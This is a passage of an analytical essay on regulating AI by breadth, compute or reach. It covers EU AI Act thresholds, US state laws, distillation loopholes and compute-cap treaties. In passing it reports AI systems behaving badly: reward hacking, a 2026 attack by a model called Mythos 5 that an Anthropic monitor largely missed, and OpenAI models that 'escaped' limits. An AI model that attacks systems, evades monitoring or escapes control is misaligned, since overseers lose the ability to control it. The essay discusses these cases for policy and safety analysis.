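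Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. That advice looks less safe after the break-ins of 2026, when one of Anthropic's monitoring systems missed nearly all of Mythos 5's attack. Taylor's work suggests a way to keep some of the protection with fewer drawbacks. Designers could require a quantilizer to have a low impact only in a chosen area, such as computers outside its test environment, and let it have larger effects elsewhere.

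## Should safety rules limit breadth or optimization?

Safety rules probably shouldn't rely on limiting breadth or optimization alone. Limits on breadth miss narrow systems that can do great harm, and limits on training computation miss the search a system does after training. Current laws use breadth and computation to decide which developers have to test their models, publish documents and report accidents, but they don't strictly limit either. Some proposals would cap computation outright.

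### What EU law measures

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Its definition of a general-purpose model is close to a test of knowledge breadth. Such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products.

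Breadth is hard to test for because there is no agreed list of tasks to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call such a list infeasible and offer an indicator instead. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission is therefore testing for breadth with a measure of search effort, training computation, which it calls "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

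Two of the Commission's examples show that the proxy is imperfect. For many language models, training takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. One model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens took 7.5 × 10²² operations, which is below the 10²³ line. Another has less than a sixth as many parameters, but its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so it took 1.3 × 10²³ operations and is above the line. The second model isn't obviously broader. The Commission's draft had set the line at 10²², according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The Commission raised it tenfold after deciding that the small academic models among its examples weren't typical of the models the Act should cover.

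The indicator is only a first guess. The guidelines exempt a model that can do only a narrow set of tasks, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. Their examples include models that transcribe speech, play chess, sharpen images or predict the weather. A model below the threshold can also count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

A second threshold applies to general-purpose models. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its developer has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer can contest this by arguing that the model isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold. The standard for "most advanced" rises as competitors improve, so a model could in principle leave the category without becoming any safer.

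Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In November, it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI can also cover narrow systems, but a 2026 amendment postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

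### What American laws measure

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's higher threshold. It also has a breadth test, since it applies only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

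New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold of 10²⁶. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Also in December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 treated one kind of narrow model more strictly than general ones. Companies had to tell the government about any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, but the threshold was 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences, such as DNA. The reasoning was that a biological model could become dangerous with a thousandth of the computation. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

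The lower threshold had a gap. Suppose a company used 10²⁵ operations to train a language model, a fifth of them on biological sequences. Those 2 × 10²⁴ operations would be 20 times the biological threshold. But the company wouldn't have had to report the model, because most of its training data wasn't biological and its total was below 10²⁶ operations.

### Four systems under these rules

The table applies the rules to four imaginary systems. Their training computation figures are assumed, but the one for the biological model is realistic. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which comes to about 2 × 10²⁴ operations by the Commission's formula.

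| System | Training operations | EU general-purpose rules | California and New York | US order of 2023 (revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech transcriber | 10²⁴ | Exempt if it can only transcribe | Not covered | Not covered |
| Large recommender | 10²⁴ | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Biological design model | 2 × 10²⁴ | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Frontier agent | 3 × 10²⁶ | Covered, with presumed systemic risk | Covered | Covered |

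Exempting the transcriber seems right if its developers built it from scratch. If they fine-tuned a general model, it might only appear narrow while still having that model's other abilities.

The recommender may affect more people than the other three systems combined, but none of these rules cover it because it only ranks posts. In the EU, the Digital Services Act covers it instead.

The biological model is the most serious omission. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk regardless of its training computation, but only if the model is general-purpose, so a narrow model can't qualify however dangerous it is. Even the 2023 order would have missed small models, such as the drug-design model that proposed thousands of toxic molecules in 2022, which almost certainly needed far fewer than 10²³ operations.

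All the rules cover the frontier agent once it is on the market. Before that, it is less clear whether the EU's Act covers it, because the Act's definition excludes models that companies use only for research and development before releasing them. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house exempts it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a service it sells. By that standard, a model that writes most of its developer's commercial software might already be covered, while one that has only been tested might not be.

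### The case for limiting computation

Computation is much easier to measure than breadth. Developers can calculate it under the guidelines by multiplying the number of chips, the time they run, their maximum speed and the share of that speed they actually use. For example, 10,000 chips with a maximum speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, running at 40% of that speed, pass 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. Developers can work this out before training begins, and the Act requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold.

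But a fixed threshold goes out of date as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Cheaper chips let ordinary models pass it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed 10²⁵ operations within months and noted that the Commission hadn't committed to an update. Better algorithms let strong models use less computation. If they halved the requirement every year, abilities that once took 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ three years later. Raising the threshold would exclude the ordinary models but miss even more of the strong, efficient models.

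Changing the threshold is also a political decision. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

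Distillation is another way to stay under the threshold. Suppose a company spends 10²⁶ operations on a large model, which then writes a trillion tokens of private training text for a small model with 8 billion parameters. Training the small model takes about 4.8 × 10²² operations. If the large model has 500 billion parameters, writing the text takes another 10²⁴ operations, which count under the guidelines for assessing systemic risk. The 10²⁶ operations that made the large model worth imitating don't count, so the small model's total is only about a tenth of the threshold. New York's legislature anticipated this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from frontier models at a computing cost of more than $5 million.

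A company can also add a lot of specialized training to someone else's model. Under the guidelines, it takes on a general-purpose developer's duties only if the added training uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. If the original training used 10²⁵ operations, the company could therefore use 3 × 10²⁴ more to train the model for cyberattacks without taking on those duties.

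### Searching after release

These thresholds count the computation used to build a model, but not the computation it uses after deployment. The guidelines' distinction makes little sense in terms of optimization power. If a developer has a model write 100 private examples and trains it on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts, but if the finished model writes 100 answers to a customer's question and the developer shows only the best, none of it counts. The rules also ignore how a system selects its answer, so they treat a quantilizer the same as a system that always picks the highest-scoring answer.

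Adding run-time computation to the training total wouldn't fix this. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, but if the model used a trillion parameters for each token, producing those tokens took about 2.6 × 10²³ operations. That is less than 3% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

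A separate, lower limit on run-time computation would have the opposite problem. Suppose 100 million people each get 1,000 tokens a day from a chatbot of the same size. Generating their recipes and emails would take about 2 × 10²³ operations every day, nearly as much as the whole Navier–Stokes search. The agents in that search, however, spent their computation on one objective. A useful rule would therefore have to limit computation per task, and regulators would need records showing which agents were working together. Companies already keep such records for billing and monitoring, but someone could avoid the limit by dividing a job between several accounts or providers.

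### A treaty with compute caps

MIRI, the institute where Jessica Taylor developed the quantilizer, published a draft treaty in November 2025 under which member countries would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. They would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered facility where inspectors could check its use.

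The draft restricts research that produces better algorithms. Regulators would therefore have to police ideas, which are much easier to hide than chips, as well as the chips themselves.

A cap of this kind ignores breadth, so by default it would ban both a chess program and a chatbot if each took 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The draft would let the body in charge make exceptions for narrow AI by allowing larger training runs in fields it considers safe, and it mentions self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Officials would then have to decide, as the Commission does, whether a model is as narrow as its developer claims. The medical exception is particularly difficult because a model that designs drugs may also be able to design poisons.

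### The case for limiting breadth

Limiting breadth would let people keep very strong tools, which is its main attraction. AlphaFold and Stockfish would remain legal however much their developers improved them, and mathematicians could have a superhuman theorem prover with no knowledge of subjects outside mathematics, such as banking. If taking control of society requires broad knowledge, as the conjunctive thesis holds, limiting breadth would remove one necessary ingredient while keeping most of the scientific benefits.

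Competition could make such limits hard to maintain. The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will replace AI systems that only give advice with systems that act, partly because working without human review is faster. If an AI takes an hour to do a job and a person takes another hour to check it, removing the person doubles the output. If a better AI does its part in one minute, removing the person makes the process 61 times as fast. The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as the AI improves, while the person's checks may become less useful. In chess contests where people and programs played as teams, people at first improved on the programs' choices, but by around 2007 more of the victories were coming from human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks.

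The second reason is that acting helps a system think. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run or how long to work on each problem can learn more from the same resources. Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This argument assumes the agent has enough experience to tell when acting doesn't help.

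This argument is about autonomy and applies less clearly to breadth. A self-driving car acts without supervision but needs no chemistry knowledge, and customers wouldn't pay more for a car that had it. Competition does seem to favor general models in work that draws on many subjects, such as programming, where OpenAI's general model o3 outperformed the specialist o1-ioi. A law that kept models narrow would therefore be a small burden in some industries and a large one in others. Companies in the heavily burdened industries would have the strongest reasons to move abroad or to call a general model narrow.

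### Limiting combinations

Aguirre wants the strictest rules to apply to systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Their developers would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they hadn't been careless. They would also have to provide extensive safety guarantees before building or releasing the system. More specialized or less autonomous systems would face lighter rules and could get protection from this liability. He also proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run systems, so his proposal covers run-time search, which current laws don't cover.

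This proposal fits the evidence about loss of control better than a limit on one property does. Of the four systems in the table, only the frontier agent is high in all three properties. But the recommender and the biological model would both count as specialized, so how well the proposal handled them would depend on its lighter rules. Liability is also a weak deterrent for the worst outcomes, since a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its value.

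Developers might also avoid the strictest category by splitting the three properties across products. One company could offer a general, intelligent model that only answers questions, and another could sell software that lets the model act for days without supervision. All three properties would be combined only when a customer connected the two products.

*Bounded AI might be viable*, by Mateusz of the research group Convergence Analysis, gives a more detailed version of the same idea. It treats every capability as a separate dimension and looks for a "Goldilocks Zone", where a system can deliver much of the benefit of superintelligence but lacks the combination of abilities that would make it catastrophic. Such a system's large effects should stay within a chosen domain, and people should be able to interrupt it before any harm becomes unacceptable. Mateusz gives AlphaFold as an existing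 example.

A laboratory assistant that searches for drugs needs capabilities such as understanding research papers and designing experiments. Its forbidden capabilities include persuasion and the computer skills to copy itself elsewhere. These sets are fairly separate, and filtering the training data might keep some forbidden subjects out. A programming agent should be able to write software but not to plant weaknesses in it deliberately. These capabilities are much harder to separate, because knowing how to avoid a weakness is most of what it takes to create one.

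Mateusz recognizes this problem and calls a domain high-risk when its useful abilities are hard to separate from its dangerous ones. His examples include medical research, self-driving cars and software for life-critical systems. He also rules out using bounded AI to automate AI safety research as a whole, because people don't understand that field well enough to set the bounds. The approach is therefore weakest in several fields where people most want powerful AI.

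Mateusz insists that the bounds should apply to the whole system, not only the model, since extra software can give a model new abilities and monitoring can restrict it. That would cover the company that sells autonomy separately, but it would also make the rules harder to administer. With 20 relevant capabilities, there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each customer's software could produce a different set, so regulators would have to decide in advance which few combinations matter.

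### Limiting reach or testing abilities

The number of people a system reaches can be easier to observe than its breadth or optimization power. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies have to assess the risks of their recommender systems, whether those systems rank content with a simple formula or a large neural network. Under the AI Act, the Commission also considers reach when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk, but only for general-purpose models.

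Limiting an agent's reach could mean requiring permission for internet access or capping how much money it can spend. For biological models, it could mean requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders, which would help even if nobody knew which model had designed a sequence. Such limits don't depend on whether a model counts as narrow. They work badly for models that anyone can download and run without restrictions, and a model with strong search may get past them, as OpenAI's escaped models did.

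The other alternative is to test directly for dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a network. This would cover narrow biological models and small, efficient models, which compute thresholds can miss. In 2025, the EU's AI Office considered benchmarks "too immature" to decide which models were general-purpose, and the guidelines warn that outside evaluators may use inconsistent methods. Testing for one dangerous ability is a narrower task than measuring generality, but a model may fail the test and still have the ability.

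Test results also depend on how hard the model searches, as they did for the cleaning-fluid service. An agent with a 0.1% chance of breaking into a network on each try would have about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in an evaluator's ten tries, but about a 63% chance in a criminal's 1,000. Evaluators therefore need to report how the success rate changes with search effort, and to test with at least as much effort as a determined user could use. They also need to run the tests in a secure environment, as the break-ins of 2026 showed.

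Lawmakers could keep compute thresholds as an easy way to decide which large models need attention first, and add ability tests for smaller models in a few dangerous fields. Biology is the most obvious place to start, because the 2023 order had already identified it and none of the EU, California or New York rules in the table clearly covers a narrow biological model today.
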